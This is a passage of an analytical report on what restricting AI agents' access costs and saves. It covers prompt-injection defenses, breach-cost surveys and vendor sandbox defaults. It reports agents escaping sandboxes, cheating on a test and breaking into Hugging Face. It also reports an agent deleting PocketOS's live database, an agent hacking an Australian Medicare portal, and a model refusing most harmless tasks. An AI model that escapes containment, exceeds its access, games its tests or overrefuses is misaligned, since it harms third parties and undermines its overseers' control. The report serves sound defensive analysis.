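CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. In the industrial maintenance test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models are probably better at writing a plan that covers what the data might contain.

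The benefit that AgentDojo can measure has shrunk even more. In a version of the test for teams of agents, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against undefended GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and not once in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. On that evidence, CaMeL would give GPT-5.5 no extra protection. But the attacks are old, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that in a large competition, some adaptive attacks worked on every leading model tested. Newer models therefore reduce the need for a defense against familiar attacks, but it remains uncertain how much one is needed against a determined attacker.

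Caution built into a model can also leave work undone. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks even though no attack was present. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it recognized the setting as a security test. If so, it might refuse far less in ordinary use.

There is less evidence that CaMeL's overhead has fallen, given how slow it was on Qwen3-max. The choice of model can affect cost more than the defense does. *CAITLYN* (2026), which has agents write their own defenses, compared nine models and found that the cost per case varied more than a hundredfold. No model had an attack success rate above 3.3%, and the most expensive, Fable 5, was no safer than much cheaper ones.

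The effect of a model is easy to mistake for the effect of a defence. *The Price of Safety* (2026) examined defences against text planted in an agent's long-term memory and found that a change of model explained most of a cost that earlier work had attributed to a defence. With the model held constant, four defences together added only 4.5% to token use. The paper also notes that researchers rarely report what such defences cost on ordinary traffic, which is nearly all of what most agents handle.

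The missing comparison would test the tool filter, the sanitizer, CaMeL and no defense on the same current model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, both on ordinary work and against attackers who know the defense. It would measure the cost in dollars per finished task, including caching, helper models and the time people spend on whatever the agent leaves undone. It would also need to record what the agent left out without saying so, since a task can look finished when the customer's most important sentence is missing.

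## What AI agent incidents have cost, and how far to trust the figures

Whether a defense is worth its extra tokens and unfinished work depends on how much loss it prevents. The shop's expected loss of $4,000 a year came from made-up numbers, but a company deciding how to restrict a real agent needs actual values for *p*, the chance of an incident, and *L*, the average loss. Published research has some evidence about *L* and very little about *p*.

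### IBM's $4.99 million average

One much-quoted number comes from a yearly study that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out for IBM. IBM (2026) reported that the 602 organizations in the latest edition, all breached between March 2025 and February 2026, lost an average of $4.99 million each. The average was $5.33 million when AI was involved and $4.70 million when it wasn't, according to *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026).

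The $630,000 difference is not a reliable measure of the extra cost of a misbehaving agent. Breaches of AI systems made up 21% of the sample, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). If those breaches had averaged $5.33 million and the rest $4.70 million, the overall average would have been $4.83 million. The reported average was $4.99 million, which requires the AI group to include about 46% of the organizations. The group therefore probably also includes breaches in which attackers used AI, for example to fake a manager's voice, or employees used chatbots without permission.

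IBM's figure for prompt injection is more relevant to AI agents. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the average cost as $5.89 million. That average rests on at most about 34 organizations, because the most common kinds of AI incident each affected 27% of those with a breached AI system. One or two large losses could therefore change it a great deal.

The total in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) also covers only the breached organization's costs, which are investigation, notifying customers, help desks, legal bills, fines and lost business. If thieves use a customer's stolen details to empty a bank account, the loss counts only if the organization pays for it. The average is therefore closer to *sL*, the share of the loss that the company bears, than to the whole loss *L*.

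Most of the numbers are estimates rather than entries in a company's accounts. In interviews, people who know about the breach mark their estimate for each category of cost on a number line. Researchers then extrapolate the value of lost customers.

### Testing the 92% figure

Among organizations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. How strongly this supports restricting access depends on how common the same gap is among other organizations. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that only four in ten organizations in the study limited access to their AI systems, so about 60% did not.

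The table shows what these percentages would imply if both measured the same thing.

| | AI-related breach | Other breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacked access controls | 116 | 245 | 361 |
| Had access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 |
| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 |

By these numbers, 32% of the organizations without controls had an AI-related breach, eight times the 4% rate among those with controls.

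However, the 92% refers to proper controls, which include job-based limits on access and a second proof of identity at login, while the 40% includes every organization that applied any access controls to its AI models and data. An organization with one weak control could therefore be counted as lacking proper controls in the first figure and as having controls in the second. If this was true of 40 of the 116 organizations, about a third, then those with AI-related breaches were as likely as the rest to have some control, and the difference disappears. That seems quite possible, because people whose AI system has just been breached are unlikely to describe its controls as proper.

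Another bias works in the opposite direction. Some organizations in the study may have no AI controls because they hardly use AI, so they also have little to breach. Including them makes going without controls look safer than it is. The published percentages don't show which bias is larger.

The 92% also seems to be mainly about who can get into an AI system, whereas least privilege for agents is about what the system can do. The shop could make its staff pass strict identity checks before using the support agent and still give the agent a key to the whole payment account. The finding that 46% of organizations secured the credentials they gave to machines and agents in AI work may be more relevant, but a company can store a credential securely without limiting what it permits.

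### Why an average cost is not an expected loss

Every organization in IBM's sample had a breach, so the study can't show how likely a breach is. Suppose a control costs $20,000 a year and halves the chance of a $4.99 million breach. If that chance is one in 100 a year, the control prevents an expected loss of $24,950 a year and is worth buying. If it is one in 1,000, the control prevents only $2,495. The break-even point is about 0.8% a year, and a company can't learn from the study whether its own chance is above or below that. Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending doesn't provide the probability of a breach either, since it takes that probability as an input.

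IBM also links particular controls to lower costs. Breaches at organizations that managed identity and access cost $225,622 less than average. As Emerging Europe points out, the study looks at each factor in isolation and doesn't establish what caused the difference. A company that manages access well probably also keeps good backups and notices intrusions sooner.

Even if access management caused the whole saving, a company with a 1% yearly chance of a breach would expect to save only $2,256 a year from lower breach costs. Access management may help more by making breaches less frequent, but the sample includes only breached organizations, so it can't be used to measure that effect.

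Averages are also a poor guide when a few losses are enormous. Suppose 99 incidents in every 100 cost $100,000 and one costs $100 million. The average is about $1.1 million, 11 times the typical loss. A researcher who sampled 100 such incidents at random would have a 37% chance of missing the $100 million losses and reporting an average of $100,000.

IBM avoids these swings by leaving out very small and very large breaches. Each breach in its 2026 sample compromised between 2,590 and 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). (That article gives the overall average as $6 million instead of $4.99 million; $6 million is roughly IBM's figure for attacks in which the criminals used AI.) So the $4.99 million average doesn't apply to a shop with 500 customers or to a bank with ten million. The shop would learn more from a median, the loss that half of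 all incidents exceed, while the bank needs to know about rare, very large losses.

IBM discloses several other limits in its 2025 edition. The sampling wasn't scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and the researchers think the sample leaned toward organizations with more mature security. They also didn't test whether organizations that declined to take part had different costs. The findings favor identity and security products that IBM sells. This is a reason to read the conclusions carefully, but it doesn't make the data wrong.

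### How often agents exceed their limits

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders about agents. According to *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026), agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of their companies. TechInformed adds that the respondents worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or considering agents, and that the survey's sponsor, Cequence Security, sells protection for agents.

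The 65% is made up of the 29% of companies where the agent's action had a measurable effect on the organization and the 36% that caught the problem before it did material harm. The 29% is more useful for estimating losses. With 202 respondents, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 23% to 35%, even if the sample were random. The 29% also isn't a value for *p*, because a company with one agent counts the same as a company with 1,000, and a measurable effect isn't necessarily expensive.

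The survey may also miss incidents. About 47% of respondents had no reliable list of their agents, and a similar share couldn't easily produce a full record of what an agent had done in the past 30 days. Some companies that reported no out-of-scope behavior may not have noticed it. The answers about access are also hard to reconcile, since 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% used least privilege when setting agents up.

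Survey results depend on the question asked. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions. That could mean the problem affects over 90% of organizations, or that many respondents weren't willing to say "never".

For *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), the data security vendor Cyera collected 7,246 public reports from incident databases, the press and online forums. It sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. This left 188 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which an AI system harmed an organization with no outside attacker involved.

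The cases show what can go wrong. The largest group, with 65 cases, involves deleted files, databases or code. But the categories add up to 218, although there are only 188 cases, and some examples involve little or no loss to a company. In one, an agent moved about $1,446 in cryptocurrency between its user's own accounts. Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise after that. It didn't count how many agents were running, so the rise could reflect more use or more reporting as well as more danger.

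Few of the cases include a dollar figure. Most that do are runaway bills, such as the $4,200 a coding agent spent in three hours by retrying a task. Three incidents are each reported to have cost $47,000, so it is worth checking whether they are the same story retold. A spending limit would reduce this kind of loss, and it plainly improves both cost and safety. It also doesn't require an estimate of how often attacks occur.

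### A deleted database at PocketOS

One of Cyera's cases shows how much limiting an agent's access can achieve. In April 2026, a coding agent running a Claude Opus model took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was supposed to be working in a test environment, but it hit a credential problem and sent a destructive command to the live system.

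PocketOS took more than two days to recover, relied partly on a three-month-old backup, and permanently lost some recent data. The incident also hurt its customers, because reservations disappeared and rental companies couldn't operate normally. Halamish and Tokarev give no dollar figure for the company's losses or its customers'.

A credential that worked only in the test environment would almost certainly have prevented this, provided the agent couldn't find a more powerful one. Keeping the backups under a separate credential would have limited the damage even if the agent had reached the live database. Both measures would probably take an engineer a few hours, or a few hundred dollars at $60 an hour, which is very little compared with two days without a working product.

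### The Hugging Face break-in

It is less certain that narrower access would have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how it happened. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. The agents worked in sandboxes, many of them without internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, an internal OpenAI package server that did have internet access.

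The agents found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory. Agents on separate tasks also used the server as a message board to share what they had found. Some then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. They broke into Hugging Face using previously unknown flaws and credentials that users had accidentally made public.

The costs to OpenAI are partly known. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent 3 million hours of processor time on the investigation. Experts value that time at $4 million to $15 million, and Forlini considers about $7 million a safe guess. OpenAI may have taken the time from its research budget instead of buying more, but research would then have had to wait, and OpenAI did delay some training. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets,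 according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The costs to others are harder to estimate. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair the damage. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the first outside AI models it tried had safety guardrails that blocked its forensic work. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, and that OpenAI had not agreed by July 27. He chose to ask for computing rather than sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The $100 million is an opening demand and may bear little relation to what Hugging Face lost.

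California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, asking a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for endangering the community at large. The state calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

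If California wins, OpenAI will bear more of the cost of the break-in. But a company's profits from a risky practice could be much larger or smaller than other people's losses, so even a final judgment might not reveal *L*.

Taking tools away from the agents would have done little to prevent the attack, because it relied on the package server's permissions. The server was another confused deputy, using its own internet access on behalf of agents that weren't supposed to have any. If staff had stocked the server with packages in advance and disconnected it from the internet, the agents could not have reached the internet through it. Giving each agent its own copy of the server would have removed the message board. Both changes would have made research slower or more expensive.

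Even then, the agents might have found another way out. They had already crashed Artifactory in early July, and after OpenAI rebuilt it, they were back on the internet by July 8. Agents that can discover new flaws in several systems are hard to contain with a single boundary. OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes and internet limits and is investing in closer monitoring.

A limit on effort might have saved money as well as reducing the risk. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check their method. The extra work didn't improve their scores. Stopping each run sooner would have cut this waste, although OpenAI would have learned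 less about what its models can do with a lot of time.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI staff asked an agent in June 2026 to research public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages that the government released to parliament.

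The agent found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may have been compromised.

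OpenAI noticed the breach in a review of billions of agent runs, and had recorded it by August 12. Because the review covered so many runs, there is no sensible way to assign a share of its cost to this incident. OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on September 10 by emailing a general mailbox. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes the prime minister's criticism of this.

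Australia bore the rest of the known cost. Security staff spent several days confirming the flaw, with analysts working overnight. The government then set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. At $60 an hour, this work would have to take about 83,000 hours to cost as much as the average breach in IBM's figures. It probably took far fewer, and a breach survey of OpenAI would not record its cost.

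Removing credentials from the agent wouldn't have helped, because it used no account or password. It needed only internet access, which its task required. OpenAI could have given it a tool that returned stored copies of web pages, so it couldn't send instructions to a live server. That would very likely have prevented the breach, but it would also have stopped the agent from requesting up-to-date tables from portals like this one, as a researcher on medical spending reasonably might. In the cost formula, the restriction lowers *pL* but raises *w*, the work delayed or lost. Nearly all of the saving would have gone to Australia, while OpenAI would have borne the lost work.

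### Data that would settle the question

To find out whether restrictions save more than they cost, researchers would need to follow a large group of agents, starting before any incident and including the great majority that never cause one. For each agent, they would record what it could do, how many tasks it ran, what its controls cost and how much work they delayed, along with every loss, split between the operator and everyone else. They could then compare agents with broad and narrow access by the chance of an incident, the median loss and the largest losses.

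If 1% of companies that give their agents broad access have a serious incident each year, and narrow access halves that rate, a study would need about 4,700 companies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Together, those 9,400 companies would be more than 15 times IBM's sample. Estimating the difference in cost would take even more companies, because a few huge losses could make up most of the total.

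Insurance claims could supply some of the missing cost data. An insurer knows how many customers made no claim, a number missing from surveys of breached companies, and it usually bases payments on invoices. Medians and upper percentiles from claims would be more useful to a small business than IBM's average. But claims leave out losses that the policy excludes, and there have been very few AI claims so far.

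A larger dataset wouldn't by itself show whether restricting agents prevents losses, because careful companies may both restrict their agents and have fewer incidents for other reasons. A platform that already plans to narrow the access its customers' keys allow could switch customers over in random order and compare losses between those who have switched and those who haven't yet. A payments company such as Stripe would be well placed to do this because it can see wrongful refunds directly, in dollars. It would still have to ask customers how much legitimate work the narrower keys had blocked.

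## What access companies give their agents, and what makes them change it

Until a platform runs that experiment, we can use the choices companies have already made to test whether cost leads developers to choose permissive designs. If it does, we would expect agents to have broad access by default, and their makers to narrow it mainly when they bear a loss themselves. Some evidence fits this prediction, but the default settings of two of the best-known coding agents don't.

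### What coding agents can do by default

OpenAI's Codex runs either on the user's own computer or on OpenAI's machines. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub's machines, in a temporary environment where it can change code and run tests, according to GitHub's *Customizing the development environment for Copilot coding agent*. The table compares their defaults, based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and GitHub's documentation on Copilot's firewall.

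| | Codex on the user's computer | Codex in the cloud | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files it can change | The project folder and temporary folders | Files in an isolated container | Files in its temporary environment |
| Network access | None | None once setup is finished | GitHub's own addresses and a list of common software sources |
| Who approves network access | The user, when Codex asks | The user, in advance | An administrator, in advance; the firewall blocks other requests and reports them on the pull request |
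| How to loosen the limits | One setting turns on the network; one flag removes the sandbox and all prompts | Allow chosen sites or the whole internet | Add sites to the list or turn the firewall off |

These defaults are stricter than the cost argument predicts. Codex in the cloud also removes stored secrets before the agent starts work. On the user's computer, Codex recommends read-only access for any folder without version control, where a bad edit would be hard to undo. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, by Bolin, still described file and network limits that the user controls.

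Other agents have looser defaults. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, reports that most agents have a sandbox but leave it off until the user turns it on. For example, Claude Code relies on its automatic checker by default, and OpenClaw runs its tools directly on the host machine unless the user chooses to put them in containers. These products do similar work, so efficiency alone can't determine the default.

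A strict default can also have gaps. Copilot's firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell, so MCP servers and setup steps can still connect to any address. GitHub warns that a sophisticated attack may get past the firewall.

### Why users loosen the limits

Users often turn off strict defaults because the defaults slow them down. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that approval prompts frustrate Codex users and often make long background jobs impossible. Some users then switch to full access, which removes the sandbox along with the prompts.

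In their illustration of 10,000 agent actions, a user who approved actions by hand would have faced 720 interruptions. At five seconds each, these would take an hour, or $60 of a programmer's time. The delay could be much longer if the user left the agent working overnight, because it might stop at the first approval request and wait until morning.

Full access saves that hour. But if it adds more than a 0.6% chance of losing $10,000 worth of work over the same 10,000 actions, the expected loss is larger than the saving. Users can easily see the time saved but have no good way to estimate the added risk.

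GitHub has changed its agent's firewall both for customers who want fewer restrictions and for those who want more. In July 2025, GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* announced an easier way to add sites to the approved list or disable the firewall. Users could also drop the recommended list to block more sites. In April 2026, GitHub let administrators enforce the firewall across a whole organization, but by default it is still set separately for each code repository. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes this default as "preserving existing behavior". A stricter default might have broken setups that already worked, so companies that want the stricter rule have to turn it on.

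OpenAI lets its own employees give Codex less access than individual customers can. OpenAI (2026) says it wants "low-risk everyday actions" with Codex to be "frictionless", and it lets common read-only commands run outside the sandbox without approval. But employees can't choose full access. For employees, Codex can reach a list of expected sites, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and searches only stored copies of web pages. Customers' administrators can impose the same limits, but where they haven't, users can choose full access.

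The argument from externalities would predict this difference. If an employee's agent leaks OpenAI's code, OpenAI bears the loss, whereas a customer bears most of the loss from its own agent. Another, more innocent explanation is that a single product has to suit both people running Codex on an ordinary laptop and customers running it inside a container that already isolates it. OpenAI recommends full access in that second case so that Codex doesn't try to build a second sandbox.

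### The October 2026 survey

Illumio, which sells software for dividing company networks into isolated segments, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. It found that 70% now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). In a separate survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half said their AI could act on its own (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

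A company would count toward the 70% if it let agents make just one kind of decision without approval, even if they still needed approval for everything else. A company that replaced approval prompts with a strict sandbox would also count, even if its agents were now safer, so the figure doesn't show that these companies have become careless.

Most respondents (84%) said they could see how AI systems reach data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. Product defaults may explain part of that gap. For example, Codex doesn't export its activity logs unless someone turns this on, which OpenAI says keeps local runs self-contained. OpenAI turns on log export for its own staff and uses the logs to investigate security alerts.

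Some companies seem to be knowingly trading safety for speed. In *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that 56% of respondents were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year earlier. Of that group, 47% let AI act autonomously in live systems, which is about 26% of everyone surveyed. This would be stronger evidence if the article also gave the share among companies unwilling to accept more risk. Of all respondents, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

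About a quarter of companies said an AI agent or tool had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares said AI had accessed data it shouldn't have or taken an unauthorized action. Illumio's headline figure of 76% with at least one "issue or warning sign" also includes companies where AI only recommended something risky, which 35% reported.

Illumio also points to an apparent contradiction. Although 69% of respondents said that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, only 25% named a defined list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. But containment from outside the agent, such as a sandbox, also limits access, and it ranked near the top. Because respondents could choose only two controls, someone who chose containment and human oversight could not also choose the list, even if their company used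 one.

Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, told Zorz that companies don't limit an agent's access because "no one wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful". They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but seldom get around to it. Illumio would benefit if companies restricted their agents, but his explanation matches what OpenAI's researchers found among Codex users.

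### Secure designs that products haven't adopted

CaMeL, which keeps text written by strangers away from the model that plans the work, was little used in commercial products as of May 2026. McKerchar found no production-grade version of it. Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI had adopted neither CaMeL nor the simpler two-model design that came before it. The sandboxes and firewalls in the table instead limit the damage after planted text has misled the agent.

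CaMeL uses extra tokens and leaves some tasks unfinished, which is one likely reason. CaMeL also takes more work to set up than a sandbox, which can enclose a command without any information about what the command does.

Even a company willing to accept all of that couldn't buy a finished product. McKerchar found a similar gap for a more modest design, in which a separate program holds the credential and makes each call in a fixed form. The agent can choose the call and fill in the inputs, but it can't change the destination or see the credential. Parts of this design exist, including the Cedar policy language, but he found no single project that supplies all of it. Low demand, the difficulty of building it, or both could explain why nobody has.

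### The Rule of Two

Meta proposed a much cheaper rule in 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. As McKerchar summarizes it, an agent should do at most two of the following:

- process untrusted input
- access sensitive systems
- change things outside itself

A developer can apply the rule in a few minutes by reviewing an agent's tools and credentials. The rule needs no extra model calls, and it blocks the most direct route for data theft, in which planted text makes an agent read private data and send it out. Parkinson and colleagues build the same limit into their pricing scheme.

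The shop's agent breaks the rule because it reads strangers' emails, looks up customers' orders and sends money. The shop could comply in several ways, but each would limit what the agent can do. If customers had to request refunds by choosing from menus on a logged-in page, the agent would no longer read untrusted text, but it couldn't handle an unusual complaint. If the agent lost access to orders, it couldn't check that the customer had bought a kettle.

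The shop could also let the agent prepare refunds and have an employee issue them. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 emails a year lead to refunds, and each takes 30 seconds of an employee's time at $60 an hour. That would cost $10,000 a year, compared with the $4,000 the shop expects to lose to wrongful refunds. If only a tenth of refunds exceed $100 and the employee issues just those, the cost falls to $1,000. The agent would still break the rule on small refunds, but a daily limit on their total would cap the loss. For this shop, a spending limit is better value than following the rule strictly.

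The rule is crude because it is based only on which kinds of ability an agent has, not on how much harm each could do. It treats an agent that can send $5 the same as one that can send $5,000. It also permits some dangerous agents. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only access to a sensitive system and the ability to change it, not text from a stranger.

Codex on its default settings roughly satisfies the rule. It might read planted instructions in a project and have access to private code, but it has no network connection to send the code out through. Network access is the setting users most want to change for convenience, but making it unrestricted gives Codex the third ability, so it no longer satisfies the rule.

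McKerchar thinks this conflict is unavoidable for many useful agents. Customers want an agent that can read their data, understand outside material and act on both. He has seen trial projects fail because the agents were too restricted to be useful.

### ServiceNow's salary test

Some excess access does not make an agent more useful. In 2025, the security team at ServiceNow, which makes software for running office processes, persuaded one of the company's own agents to change employees' salaries. The agent was supposed to handle routine personnel requests, but it could also call a function that wrote to the salary database, and nothing stopped it from doing so.

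*ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) is a secondhand account of an interview that Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, gave to Analytics India Magazine. Cross doesn't report which permissions ServiceNow took away from the agent. The article mostly gives general advice. For example, an agent that answers questions about vacation days should have read-only access to leave balances, and a person should approve high-risk actions such as changes to financial records. Casey also wants companies to test and approve changes to an agent's tools and instructions as carefully as changes to any other live software.

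An agent that answers questions about vacation days never needs to change a salary, so the need to avoid losing useful work can't explain this permission. Perhaps nobody noticed that the agent had it, or perhaps it came bundled with functions the agent did need, and separating them would have taken a little time. ServiceNow found the problem by attacking its own agent, before an outsider did.

### What OpenAI changed after its incidents

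OpenAI made much larger sacrifices after the Hugging Face break-in. In August 2026, it paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety work, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

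A second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI's monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. In October, OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

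OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, set out the new arrangements. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, they work like this:

1. During research, models train in isolated environments without live internet access. OpenAI tests the isolation by having teams of its own models try to escape.
2. If a research model does reach the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. Staff can also halt a job, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. If the halting system itself goes down, output from frontier research models stops too.
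3. Before employees can use a model for other work, OpenAI tests its behavior and checks that monitors can detect unsafe actions. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review.
4. Another review comes before public release. It follows further tests, including some by outsiders, and an examination of alerts from employees' use.

OpenAI removes a model's internet access at the first stage and restores it at the third, when the model can also use company systems. From then on, the company relies more on testing and monitoring than on isolation. That is a reasonable compromise if the tests work, since an agent without access to company systems would be little use to employees. OpenAI doesn't claim that its isolated environments can't be breached.

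All of this delays work. OpenAI acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence of safety slows its releases, and it has held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until they met its standards. In the cost formula, the company accepted higher values of *B*, *r* and *w* to reduce *pL*.

The timing gives some clues about why. By August, OpenAI had already suffered bad publicity and faced an expensive investigation, so it was bearing more of the loss from agent incidents itself. The argument from externalities predicts that a company will add protection in that situation. California's lawsuit can't have caused either pause or the October announcement, because the state didn't sue until November 16, although OpenAI may have expected legal trouble.

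But OpenAI had also learned that its models were better at escaping than it had assumed, which would justify more protection even if its share of the losses stayed the same. The second pause fits this explanation better because it followed a near miss, and EconoTimes reports no outside victim. OpenAI may still have feared that a second public incident would be far more expensive than the first.

### Cost, demand, ignorance or immature tools

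The best-supported reason for giving coding agents broad access is that restrictions slow users down. OpenAI's researchers and Illumio both point to this friction, and McKerchar makes a similar point about over-restricted agents. None of them cites token costs. Customer demand is largely the same problem from the vendor's side, since users want looser settings because strict ones slow them down.

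Ignorance seems to matter more in companies that deploy agents for office work, as at ServiceNow. The figures from the survey sponsored by Cequence imply that at least 61% of respondents were confident their agents had no excess access but hadn't set those agents up with least privilege. Cequence says these agents run on broad standing permissions, which companies review periodically, rarely or never. Some agents may need broad permissions for their jobs, but a company that never reviews the permissions can't know whether its agents do.

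CaMeL is probably missing from products because the tools are immature, which may also explain some of the uneven use of simpler controls. Until April 2026, for instance, a company with hundreds of repositories couldn't enforce Copilot's firewall on all of them with a single setting. But immature tools can't explain why an agent's sandbox is off when its maker has already built one.

These four explanations overlap. Surveys will not separate them, because a manager who says security was too difficult might mean any of them. Vendors could learn more by changing one thing at a time and recording what customers do.

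| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | Make an automatic checker free for some business accounts, chosen at random | Those accounts bypass the checker less often |
| Customer demand | Start some new users with no network access and others with a short list of approved sites | Most users with no access soon turn it on |
| Ignorance | Send some companies a list of permissions their agents haven't used in 90 days | Those companies remove many more permissions than the rest |
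| Immature tools | Compare companies' use of Copilot's firewall before and after April 2026 | Many companies enforced it as soon as one switch could do so |

The last test has no random comparison group, so its results would be harder to interpret. For example, companies may have tightened their firewalls in mid-2026 because of the Hugging Face break-in. GitHub could reduce this problem by using only data from April to June.

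The test of customer demand may be the most useful to vendors. If most users keep whatever network setting they start with, vendors could make the default stricter without losing many customers. But if most turn the network on within a week, a stricter default would protect few people for long, and vendors would do better to make limited access more convenient than full access.
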